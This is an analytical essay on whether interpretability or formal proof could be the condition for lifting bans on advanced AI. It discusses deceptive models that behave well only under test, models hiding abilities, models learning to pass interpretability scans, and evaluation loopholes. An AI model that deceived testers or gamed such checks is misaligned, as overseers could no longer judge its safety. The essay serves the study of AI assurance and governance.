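# Interpretability and formal verification as conditions for permitting advanced AI

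## Bans on advanced AI that end when safety can be shown

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would ban developers from building systems beyond a certain level of capability until someone can show that they are safe. Such a ban needs a release condition, meaning a stated test that developers must pass before governments lift or relax it. The test could come from interpretability, in which researchers try to read a model's internal workings, or from formal verification, in which they prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Whether either could serve as the release condition depends on how developers make current AI systems and on how much they can establish through testing, the usual way of checking those systems.

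### The Statement on Superintelligence

A prominent example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the preamble describes as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, some through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

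The Statement's two conditions for lifting the ban are scientific consensus and public buy-in. A technical tool could help produce evidence that leads scientists to agree, but no tool can supply the public's consent. The conditions are also only a minimum, since the phrase "not lifted before" does not commit anyone to lifting the ban once both are met. The Statement does not mention interpretability, formal verification or any other method, and it leaves open what would bring scientists to agree.

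Signatories describe the required standard of safety differently. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who wants science to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the Statement is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio's standard is much stricter than Russell's, so a tool that could show a system meets Russell's might fall well short of showing that it meets Bengio's. Hardin also reports an American poll, released by the institute in support of its own campaign, in which 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

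Opponents doubt that such a ban could become law. In *Superintelligence*, a debate on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that a statute would have to define superintelligence and would probably catch useful systems as well, such as one that had solved the open problems of mathematics and reasoned about law better than any person but was not dangerous. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that the law need not define superintelligence. Regulators could list the harms that society will not accept, and a developer would have to satisfy independent experts that its system will not cause them, much as drug makers do with clinical trials. Tegmark's answer avoids the problem of definition by making the ban depend almost entirely on the release condition.

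### How developers make a model

A conventional program consists of instructions that a programmer wrote, and another programmer can read them to find out what the program will do. General-purpose AI models are instead produced by training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that a model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight". During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and, when the network makes a mistake, adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance.

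The first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising others. The network acquires whatever internal patterns reduce its errors, without anyone writing rules for how it should recognise a face or answer a question. In a model that processes images, early layers might detect edges, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects.

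The weights therefore determine the model's behaviour, but inspecting them does not explain it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Researchers can sometimes find features in these numbers that go with particular inputs or outputs, and can switch the features on. Scher and colleagues regard the model as otherwise opaque. In their view, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training, and nobody can edit the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and other researchers may think that features can be found more often. Whatever the merits of a halt, an inspector with the complete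 file of weights has only a very long list of unlabelled numbers.

### Why good behaviour under test is weak evidence

Developers cannot tell from a model's weights whether it is safe, so they test it. According to Bengio and colleagues, they typically alternate between refining a model and testing it until the results satisfy them. Such tests have limits even when the model is not deceptive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, notes that tests sample particular tasks and conditions, and may leave out the tools, users and permissions that the system will encounter once deployed. It adds that a test may show that a system can carry out a task, but gives little information about when the system would attempt it unprompted or how reliably it would succeed.

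A deceptive model raises a harder problem. The term refers to a model that behaves well under test because it is under test, while its aims differ from those it shows. A safe model and a deceptive one would then produce the same clean record, and the record cannot tell an examiner which of them is on the bench. Elementary probability makes the point exact. Write D for "the model is deceptive" and S for "the model is safe", and suppose for simplicity that no other case exists. After a pass, the odds are

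P(D | pass) / P(S | pass) = [P(D) / P(S)] × [P(pass | D) / P(pass | S)].

More testing helps an examiner judge whether a model is deceptive only where safe and deceptive models would behave differently. Suppose, for illustration, that an examiner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, and that a safe model passes a test 99 times in 100. If a deceptive model would pass only 20 times in 100, a pass lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If a deceptive model would also pass 99 times in 100, the chance stays at 10 per cent, however many tests of the same sort the model passes.

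Part of what this scenario requires already exists. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This finding weakens the assumption that a model's behaviour in the laboratory is representative of its behaviour outside it. It does not establish that any current model has hidden aims, since a model can recognise a test without having them.

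### Two sources of evidence beyond behaviour

Interpretability methods examine a model's internal numbers, including its weights and the values it calculates while processing an input, to find out what the model represents and how it computes its outputs. These methods appeal to people worried about deception because, if a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, its computations should contain some trace of that. An examiner with good enough methods might find the trace even when the outputs give no sign of it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a requirement along these lines, under which developers would have to demonstrate that they understand their models.

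Formal verification is machine-checkable proof that, under stated assumptions, a system meets its specification, a mathematical statement of what it must or must not do. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro traces the idea to Alan Turing, who showed in 1949 how to prove a program correct, and adds that most programmers have found the method too difficult to use. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, not just the cases somebody tested. A proof about effects outside the computer also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want to combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative safety guarantee.

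Interpretability and formal verification could provide evidence that does not rest on behaviour alone, so people who want a ban on advanced AI to end once safety is shown turn to them. These people want assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system will not cause a given harm. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, describes what assurance should consist of in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his book-length essay *Keep The Future Human*. He defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. Makers of other dangerous products already publish such figures, for example the average time between failures, in safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aguirre thinks formal proof could bring the same discipline to AI. His example is a proof that a human can shut a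 program down, though he concedes that current methods work only for short programs and simple properties.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions, and two ways to be wrong

A ban on advanced AI can make results from interpretability or formal verification either necessary or sufficient for ending it. If they are necessary, the ban cannot end without them, but other requirements may also apply. For example, a country might refuse to license any model whose developer could not explain its workings, and still demand tests, security measures and a parliamentary vote. The risk is that the tools never mature and a temporary ban becomes permanent. If the results are sufficient, they end the ban by themselves, so weak tools would let dangerous systems through.

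These failures correspond to two errors: false release, which lifts the limit on a dangerous system, and false hold, which keeps it on a safe one. Tegmark illustrates false release with thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He places the disaster in the United States, but most of the victims were born elsewhere, largely in Europe. The American regulator had held the drug back while it asked for more evidence. Until the harm came to light, that decision must have looked like a false hold to the company that wanted to sell the drug. An authority enforcing a ban on AI would face the same difficulty, because a justified refusal and an excessive one look alike from the outside.

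Ball gives more weight to false hold because he expects advanced systems to speed up science greatly and fears that a ban would forfeit much of that gain. Aguirre accepts that waiting would do harm, including by slowing progress against disease, but argues that this is the lesser error, because humanity can still get the benefits later but may not recover from a catastrophe. His argument is strongest for a short ban, since people who die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have helped cure never get those benefits, and their number grows each year that the condition goes unmet. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for policymakers in general, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

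Ball also objected that nobody can prove a negative, which affects how anyone could write a release condition. He pointed out that the American aviation regulator does not ask a manufacturer to prove that an aircraft will never crash, and instead requires specific claims about components and about how the company manages risk. Tegmark agreed with this description and added that the government also wants an overall figure, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure. The two men are closer on this point than their positions on a ban suggest. The remaining question is whether anyone can calculate a comparable figure for an AI system.

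Ball also objected that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and studying them in a confined setting. Under a ban, he argued, only an authorised group could do this, and that group would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in existence. This objection applies to interpretability, because its methods need a trained model to examine, but it applies less to some kinds of proof. Omohundro proposes software "harnesses" that check each action an AI system proposes against safety rules before carrying it out, and engineers could in principle verify a harness before the model inside it exists.

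### A limit that a machine enforces

Most proposals, including the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, leave enforcement to states, but a few writers have imagined giving it to a powerful AI. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, sketched a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots, whose goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its mission. It would be designed to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Asked what would happen if the hard problems were still unsolved by then, Goertzel suggested starting it again, perhaps with a "more sophisticated condition for ceding control". If people solved them after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, a delay he was content to accept. Tegmark's "Gatekeeper", in the Future of Life Institute's *Summary of 12 AI Aftermath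 Scenarios*, is a superintelligent AI whose purpose is to prevent the creation of another one.

A machine that enforced a ban on advanced AI until safety was shown would need a safety test that a machine can check. Formal proof suits this role because a short program can accept or reject a proof, whereas deciding whether scientific consensus or public buy-in exists takes human judgement. Omohundro argues more generally that contracts enforced by technology instead of courts need precise rules and rigorous checking. But as the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI* records, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe "nanny" to enforce the delay would require solving most of the problems that the delay was meant to give people time to solve. Its builders would need convincing evidence that it was safe on the first day of the ban, before the research that the ban was supposed to protect.

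### Law and treaty

No law or treaty now in force appears to make interpretability or formal verification a condition for lifting a ban on advanced AI. Such a condition requires a ban, and Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for an international halt did not yet exist. Within individual countries, Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

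## The case for mathematical proof as the condition

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only formal verification can make artificial general intelligence (AGI) controllable. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. They want proof to be a necessary condition for running any powerful AI system, and they expect developers to be able to meet this condition soon because AI would do most of the proving.

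### Why proof might be the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro begin their argument by asking engineers to plan for an AGI that is malicious or serves malicious people. They expect any AGI to be able to break into computers as well as the best human hackers. A safeguard that prevents accidents may not stop such an adversary, which will look for a case where the safeguard fails.

The next step relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which establishes that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so the two authors infer that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AGI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it. They conclude that society needs technology that has a proof of safety.

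This inference is sound for a precisely stated property of a precisely described machine, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find. Checking every state would count as a proof, but a memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical proofs have to exploit some structure in the system, so it is often better to write a program and its proof together than to look for a proof afterwards.

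A proof might also exist without anyone knowing it. People would then have to judge safety from other evidence, which an adversary could fake or manipulate, so the proof has to be written out in a form that a machine can check. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an unproven system could turn out to be safe, but they deny that anyone could be sure of it in advance. Their subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI", but in the text they write more cautiously that proof "may be the only guaranteed solution".

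They reject the alternatives for similar reasons. Training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but does not eliminate it, and they cite a theoretical result that a model trained this way remains vulnerable to hostile prompts. Testing can reveal problems but cannot show that none remain. Careful development is not enough either, because other people can copy and alter the models. Meta shared a language model with academic researchers, and it leaked within a week.

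### Turning a network into code

Few people expect to prove much about a large neural network directly, and Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models far too messy for such proofs. They would use networks to learn how to do a task and then replace them with ordinary software. Networks learn well because an algorithm can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the errors, and so improve the network step by step. A search through all possible programs lacks this information. After training, this advantage no longer matters and the network is only one of many ways to run the computation, so they expect no loss of performance from replacing it. Their evidence comes from basic tasks, such as interpolating between data points in a few dimensions, and is thin support for a claim about systems as complex as language models.

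The software they want is "proof-carrying code", an idea that the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Such a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Producing one takes four steps:

1. AI discovers the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires.
2. People write the specification, with help from AI.
3. AI writes code to meet the specification.
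4. AI proves that the code meets it.

An AI could write the code directly, much as physicists can write down how objects fall even though their brains are as opaque as any neural network. But Tegmark and Omohundro argue that humans are the only species that can do this fairly well, so an AI might need to reach the level of AGI before it could explain its own skills in code, which some researchers think would be too late. Alternatively, a second AI with full access to the trained network could extract the algorithm using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a network's computation step by step. Interpretability then supplies the algorithm, and the assurance comes from a proof about it.

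Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried this extraction on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. Their method, MIPS, translates the internal states into whole numbers, which turns the network into a machine with a finite number of states. It then searches for formulas that reproduce the machine's moves between states and writes the result as a Python program. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4, a language model, did not solve. GPT-4 solved 30 in total. Extraction can therefore find programs that a language model misses. However, every task in the test had an algorithm to find, and nobody knows whether a compact program exists for something like giving medical advice.

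For harder cases, Tegmark (2025) conjectured in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that as networks become more intelligent they will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. He pointed out that cats cannot write programs, while people can write down a modest part of what they know. If he is right, the most capable systems would be the easiest to replace with verified software. But the comparison with cats and people is only an analogy, and people who write excellent programs still cannot write down how they recognise a face. On the narrower task of writing a program and its proof from a formal specification, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) found in *A benchmark for vericoding* that existing language models succeeded in 27 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the programming language.

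### Finding a proof and checking one

People could not read the proofs that a powerful AI system would need, but a simple program could check them. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. To find a proof, an AI must search a space of possible strings that grows exponentially with their length, but a program can check it by going through the list once and confirming each step. Similarly, it takes some trial and error to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, but only a moment to check that 83 × 97 is right. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, whose checker is 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

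The AI that writes a proof does not have to be trustworthy, because a checker tests every step. Suppose a deceptive model claims that a dangerous program meets the specification. If the claim is false, any proof the model writes must contain a step that breaks a rule, and the checker will reject it. Greater intelligence does not help the model, since the checker has no judgement to influence. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. People would need to understand only the checker and the specification, and to trust the hardware that runs the checker. A valid proof would not protect against harms that the specification leaves out.

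Finding proofs remains the hard part. The two authors hope AI will make it easier by splitting a proof into parts. If each symbol has two possible values, a search for a proof of 40 symbols covers about a trillion strings, while separate searches for two halves of 20 symbols cover about two million. Programmers already divide large programs into small functions, so many proofs about software should split the same way.

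Formal verification is also limited in principle. According to a theorem in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. Attaching a separate proof to each case avoids the need for one verifier that works out every answer itself, but it helps only where a proof exists. If release required a proof, the checker would therefore turn away some safe systems, but it would still accept none that violated the specification.

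Tegmark and Omohundro would build the checker into hardware. A chip would run only programs with a valid proof that they meet its requirements, and other dangerous machines would have similar locks. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus and release it from drones. The group could not provide the proofs of safety required to run the AI in a data centre, synthesise the DNA or fly the drones, so it would fail at each step. Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the chips that run AGI and the factories that make them. They argue that none of this has to wait for a formal definition of "harm", because some useful properties are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

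### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops these ideas into a more general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and Russell. The framework does not require replacing the network with code, and it allows a bound on the probability of failure where nobody can prove that failure is impossible.

Dalrymple and colleagues draw on other branches of engineering to argue for numerical estimates of safety. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. They doubt that testing alone could do the same for AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also give imprecise estimates of failure rates. If an autonomous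 car drives a million miles without needing help, they conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. Even this conclusion is generous, because a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. It also assumes that conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

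The framework has a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification is written in the world model's terms, so it can refer only to things the world model represents. The verifier takes the AI system, the world model and the specification, and produces a certificate of how far the system satisfies the specification. A regulator would examine this certificate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also define these parts mathematically. They represent the AI system as a policy π, a rule that chooses each action in the light of everything the system has observed and done. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the exact probabilities. The specification gives every pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or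 estimates that score. If the score measures the risk of harm, the guarantee takes the form

P(harm | π, m) ≤ p,

where p is the highest risk that society will accept. Ideally, collective deliberation would set it.

The bound is conditional on the world model. Suppose that the model has a probability of at most δ of being wrong. Even if harm were certain whenever it was wrong, the total risk would satisfy

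P(harm) ≤ p + δ.

A proof that harm is impossible within the model makes p zero but leaves δ unchanged. Replying to a critic online, Martinez Suñe objected to the suggestion that supporters promise a zero failure rate, and pointed out that the specification may refer to probabilities of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Each part has its own scale, so level 5 for a world model is not equivalent to level 5 for a verifier.

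| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions remain implicit in the training data and the system's design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The opinions of a pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
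| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | An automated search for failures that uses only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI wrote and people audited in every part | An automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
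| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | A complete statement of everything people might want | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | – | – | A search that also states how much it has not yet covered |
| 9 | – | – | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
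| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, which rules out even elaborate automated testing. A formal proof needs only level 9, because people can rely on the simple checker without reading the proof. Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and its social effects more loosely. Nobody can predict people accurately, so where the world model has to include them, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it should allow a range of behaviour and that the verifier should confirm that the specification holds across the whole range.

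The AI can remain opaque under this framework, because the verifier can check its outputs much as Omohundro's harness would. A certificate can also expire, so that the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it is verified again. While the system runs, a monitor can look for signs that the world model is wrong and, if it finds any, hand control to a simpler backup. Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate specification or world model for open-ended tasks, and the framework's proponents agree that both are difficult.

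### A reservoir with a certificate

A small example of my own is a reservoir that can hold 100 units of water.

Water flows in at no more than 5 units an hour, and an open gate releases 8 units an hour. A controller measures the level once an hour and keeps the gate open for the next hour if the level is 80 or above. Otherwise it keeps the gate closed. The specification is that the level never passes 85. The world model consists of the limit on inflow, the rate of release and the rule that the level changes by inflow minus release. It allows any inflow from 0 to 5 and includes no weather forecast, so the proof has to cover every inflow in that range.

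Let x be the level at an hourly check, where x is at most 85, and let t be the time since that check, from 0 to 1 hour.

- If x is below 80, the gate is closed, and the level is at most x + 5t, which is less than 80 + 5 = 85.
- If x is between 80 and 85, the gate is open, and the level is at most x + 5t − 8t = x − 3t, which is no more than 85.

In both cases the level stays at or below 85 for the whole hour, up to and including the next check, when the same reasoning applies. So if the level is at most 85 at the first check, it will never pass 85. The proof covers every pattern of rainfall that the world model allows.

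The certificate assumes that the level starts at 85 or below, that the gauge is accurate, that the controller never misses a check, and that the gate works at once and at its full rate. If the gauge reads 3 units too low, the level can reach 88. If the gate jams shut when the level is 85, the reservoir could be full three hours later. The limit on inflow also has to hold at every moment. If the world model limited inflow only to 5 units in any hour, all 5 could arrive in the first minute, the level could rise to almost 90, and the proof would fail.

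Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to quantify such doubts. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chance that some assumption fails is one in a million each hour, the reservoir stays within its limit for a year, or 8,760 hours, with a probability of at least 99.1 per cent. If the chance is one in 10,000, that lower bound falls to about 42 per cent. The proof is the same in both cases, and only the evidence about gates, gauges and rain differs. They see an advantage in requiring developers to state such assumptions openly, because regulators and the public could then challenge them.

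### Aguirre's closed gates

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a guarantee of this sort one of the conditions for lifting a ban. He wants governments to close the "gates" to superintelligence and to AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The gates would stay closed until people could build such systems with a safety guarantee, by which he means a number and a reason to believe it.

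He would enforce this mainly by limiting computation, which regulators can measure and which depends on chips from a few companies. The initial caps would be 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. He admits that computation is only a rough proxy for capability, and capability a rough proxy for risk. In his example of how governments might proceed, the United States first asks companies to stop any training run above the cap, and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not follow. Licensing comes next, and then an international agency, which could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if this was "deemed safe and advisable (at say the level of provable safety guarantees)".

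This parenthesis tentatively makes proof a way to end a ban. The word "say" presents proof as one example of a high enough standard, so proof is not strictly necessary. Nor is it sufficient, since raising the cap must also be "advisable". Aguirre's appendices also set out five risk tiers with different requirements.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
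| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels, and independent safety audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The national authority's approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, and requirements for cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
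| RT-4 | Above either cap on computation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

GPT-4 is strong only in generality by Aguirre's examples, so it belongs in RT-1. RT-3, the tier for AGI, is the first to require a guarantee. The table is more permissive about AGI than his main text, where he proposes prohibiting full AGI and wants the most dangerous systems to have quantitative guarantees before development. The table would let a developer whose AGI stayed below the caps train it with only an approved plan, and would require the guarantee only for deployment. This difference matters if a system could cause harm during training or testing.

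He would also make developers of systems that are strong in all three respects strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove fault. Developers could escape strict liability if their system was small, weak, narrow or passive, or if they could guarantee its safety. A proof would be enough for this last exemption, but so would a risk analysis that found negligible expected harm. To make proof more achievable, Keep The Future Human calls for a large American programme to develop formal verification.

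### Who proposes a ban

Of these authors, only Aguirre proposes a limit on development that proof could help to lift. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a permanent rule about running AI, under which powerful hardware would execute only code that comes with a proof. Each program would be approved separately, so there would be no single date on which a ban ended. They compare this to drug approval, except that chips would enforce the rule. They do not propose to stop training powerful networks, and their plan depends on networks to discover the algorithms that verified code would use. The plan therefore offers less protection against a network that is dangerous before anyone has extracted code from it. Tegmark has since supported a ban on superintelligence, but in his debate with Ball he described the release condition as review by independent experts and did not insist on proof.

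Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to justify high confidence that their systems are safe, and that testing alone is not enough for this. They propose this as a standard, but do not call for a halt until proof is available. They recommend research on the whole range of methods, including inexpensive tests, because nobody knows which methods will be ready when dangerous systems arrive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is also a research agenda. It describes formal verification as giving a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. A ban that only such a proof could end would therefore have stayed in force in 2025, whether or not the banned systems were dangerous.

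## The case for understanding the model as the condition

Proposals based on proof either replace the neural network with code or leave it opaque and check what it does. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger instead proposed requiring developers to understand the networks they train. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, later argued that tools for looking inside a model must mature before AI becomes much more powerful. Neither called for a ban on advanced AI, but anyone who wants a ban to end once developers understand their models has to rely on arguments like theirs.

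### Hubinger's proposal

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a report on its tests, including one of whether the model could replicate itself without human help. Hubinger, writing that month, welcomed such tests as a way to measure what a model can do, but doubted that they could eventually show whether its aims were safe. He proposed that evaluators also judge the developer, who would have to explain what sort of model training had produced and why. The evaluators would then check the reasons for believing that the model was not dangerous, as well as its behavior.

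Hubinger's main reason is deception. A tester who looks for deception in a finished model may face a highly capable adversary that is trying to avoid detection, a problem developers don't have if they prevent deception from arising during training. He therefore suspects that checking whether a model is safe could be harder than finding a training method that reliably produces safe models. He also worries about a model that has no hidden aims of its own but predicts what a deceptive AI would do and acts accordingly.

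Hubinger trusts tests of ability more than tests of aims because further training can expose a hidden ability. If a model pretends to be bad at finding flaws in software, an examiner can train it on that task, and the training will adjust its weights to correct the poor answers. The model could keep hiding its ability only if it could manipulate how training changes it, which Hubinger thinks would probably take advanced skill. But a model that pretends to have good aims already gives the answers that training rewards, so there are no errors to correct.

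Hubinger would use this difference to link the two kinds of evaluation. Evaluators would measure a model's capability by its behaviour and demand more understanding as capability rose. He gives no formula, but the rule amounts to

permit the model only if U ≥ r(C),

where C is the model's measured capability, U is the understanding that its developer has demonstrated, and r(C) is the understanding required at that level of capability. The function r rises with C. A ban on advanced AI is then the case in which, above some capability, r(C) exceeds anything that developers can currently demonstrate. The ban would end for one level of capability at a time, so methods that were good enough to release one model might not be good enough for its successor. The rule also relies on an honest value of C, because a model that hid some of its abilities would face too low a requirement.

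Hubinger also worries that governments might settle on a system in which outside auditors test a model's behaviour but cannot look inside it or examine the versions saved during training. If passing such an audit came to count as proof that a model was safe, companies would have little reason to work on deception that the audit could not detect. Requiring companies to understand their models would direct their effort towards that problem.

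He also thinks the demand would be politically achievable because most people find it reasonable. In his view, machine learning specialists have got used to deploying powerful systems they do not understand, which would be far from normal in any other industry. This comparison is too sweeping, since doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a settled account of how they work, relying instead on evidence from patients. But a drug cannot recognise a clinical trial and behave better during it. Hubinger's argument from deception is therefore a better reason than the custom of other industries for holding AI to a stricter standard than medicine.

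### What would count as understanding

Hubinger points out a large gap in his own proposal. He found it "very unclear what it would look like" to prove that you understand a model, and he considered existing ways of scoring understanding inadequate. He could only list what a good standard would need.

The condition should not prescribe a method, because techniques change and companies would accept a flexible standard more readily. Hubinger explicitly does not ask for mechanistic interpretability. A developer could instead give a convincing account of why its training process would produce a safe model. His scheme requires understanding above some level of capability, and interpretability is one way to demonstrate it.

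The standard should also demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. Setting that level is hard because it is not clear anyone has yet understood any model that well. In comments on his own proposal, Hubinger added that the standard should cover the worst case. An explanation might account for a model's behaviour on nearly all ordinary inputs and still miss the rare input that leads to disaster. An examiner who accepted such an explanation would be little better off than one who had only tested behaviour.

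Another idea in the comments is to ask a developer to correct a fault in a model solely by removing examples from its training data. A developer who succeeds has shown some knowledge of what the model learned from which data, whereas adding examples of good behaviour can suppress a fault whose cause nobody knows. Taken literally, the test would require retraining the model, which Hubinger agreed would be too expensive for the largest models. He hoped someone could find a cheaper approximation.

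His other idea is to require developers to establish exactly why each model failure happened. Hubinger thinks that a developer who had explained every previous failure would have met a high standard, possibly high enough to prevent a catastrophe. Air accident investigators improve safety in a similar way. The approach works only if AI advances slowly enough for small failures to come before large ones, and Hubinger expects that at some point a failure could be impossible to recover from.

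He would keep behavioural tests, partly because they might uncover the first deceptive model, which researchers could then study. He claims only that such tests will not be sufficient for highly capable models without a standard of understanding as well.

### Amodei's medical scan

In April 2025 Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on how the tools might develop. He compares the goal of interpretability to a precise MRI scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, treat any problems with more training and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment.

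Like Hubinger, Amodei distrusts outward behaviour as evidence of a model's honesty. He compares asking a model about its aims to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is clearly unreliable. He makes a similar argument about misuse. Developers now learn of a trick for bypassing their safeguards only when somebody finds it, whereas seeing how the model works inside might let them block all such tricks systematically.

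He also expects interpretability to help settle whether the danger is real. In 2025 he saw no solid evidence from realistic settings that models deceive people to gain power, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". Some people want to use interpretability to end a ban, but results like these could first give governments grounds to impose one.

A scan is useful as a check only while it remains independent of training. Amodei warns developers against training a model directly to produce good scan results, because the model could learn to look healthy on the scan without being safe. He adds that even using the results too often to decide what to change in training gradually spoils them. A release condition would create strong pressure to do exactly this. Suppose that a scan misses a dangerous model one time in 20, and that a developer whose model fails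 keeps making new versions until one passes. If every version is dangerous and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 14 versions passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

The accuracy of a single scan would therefore tell a regulator little unless the regulator also knew how many versions had failed.

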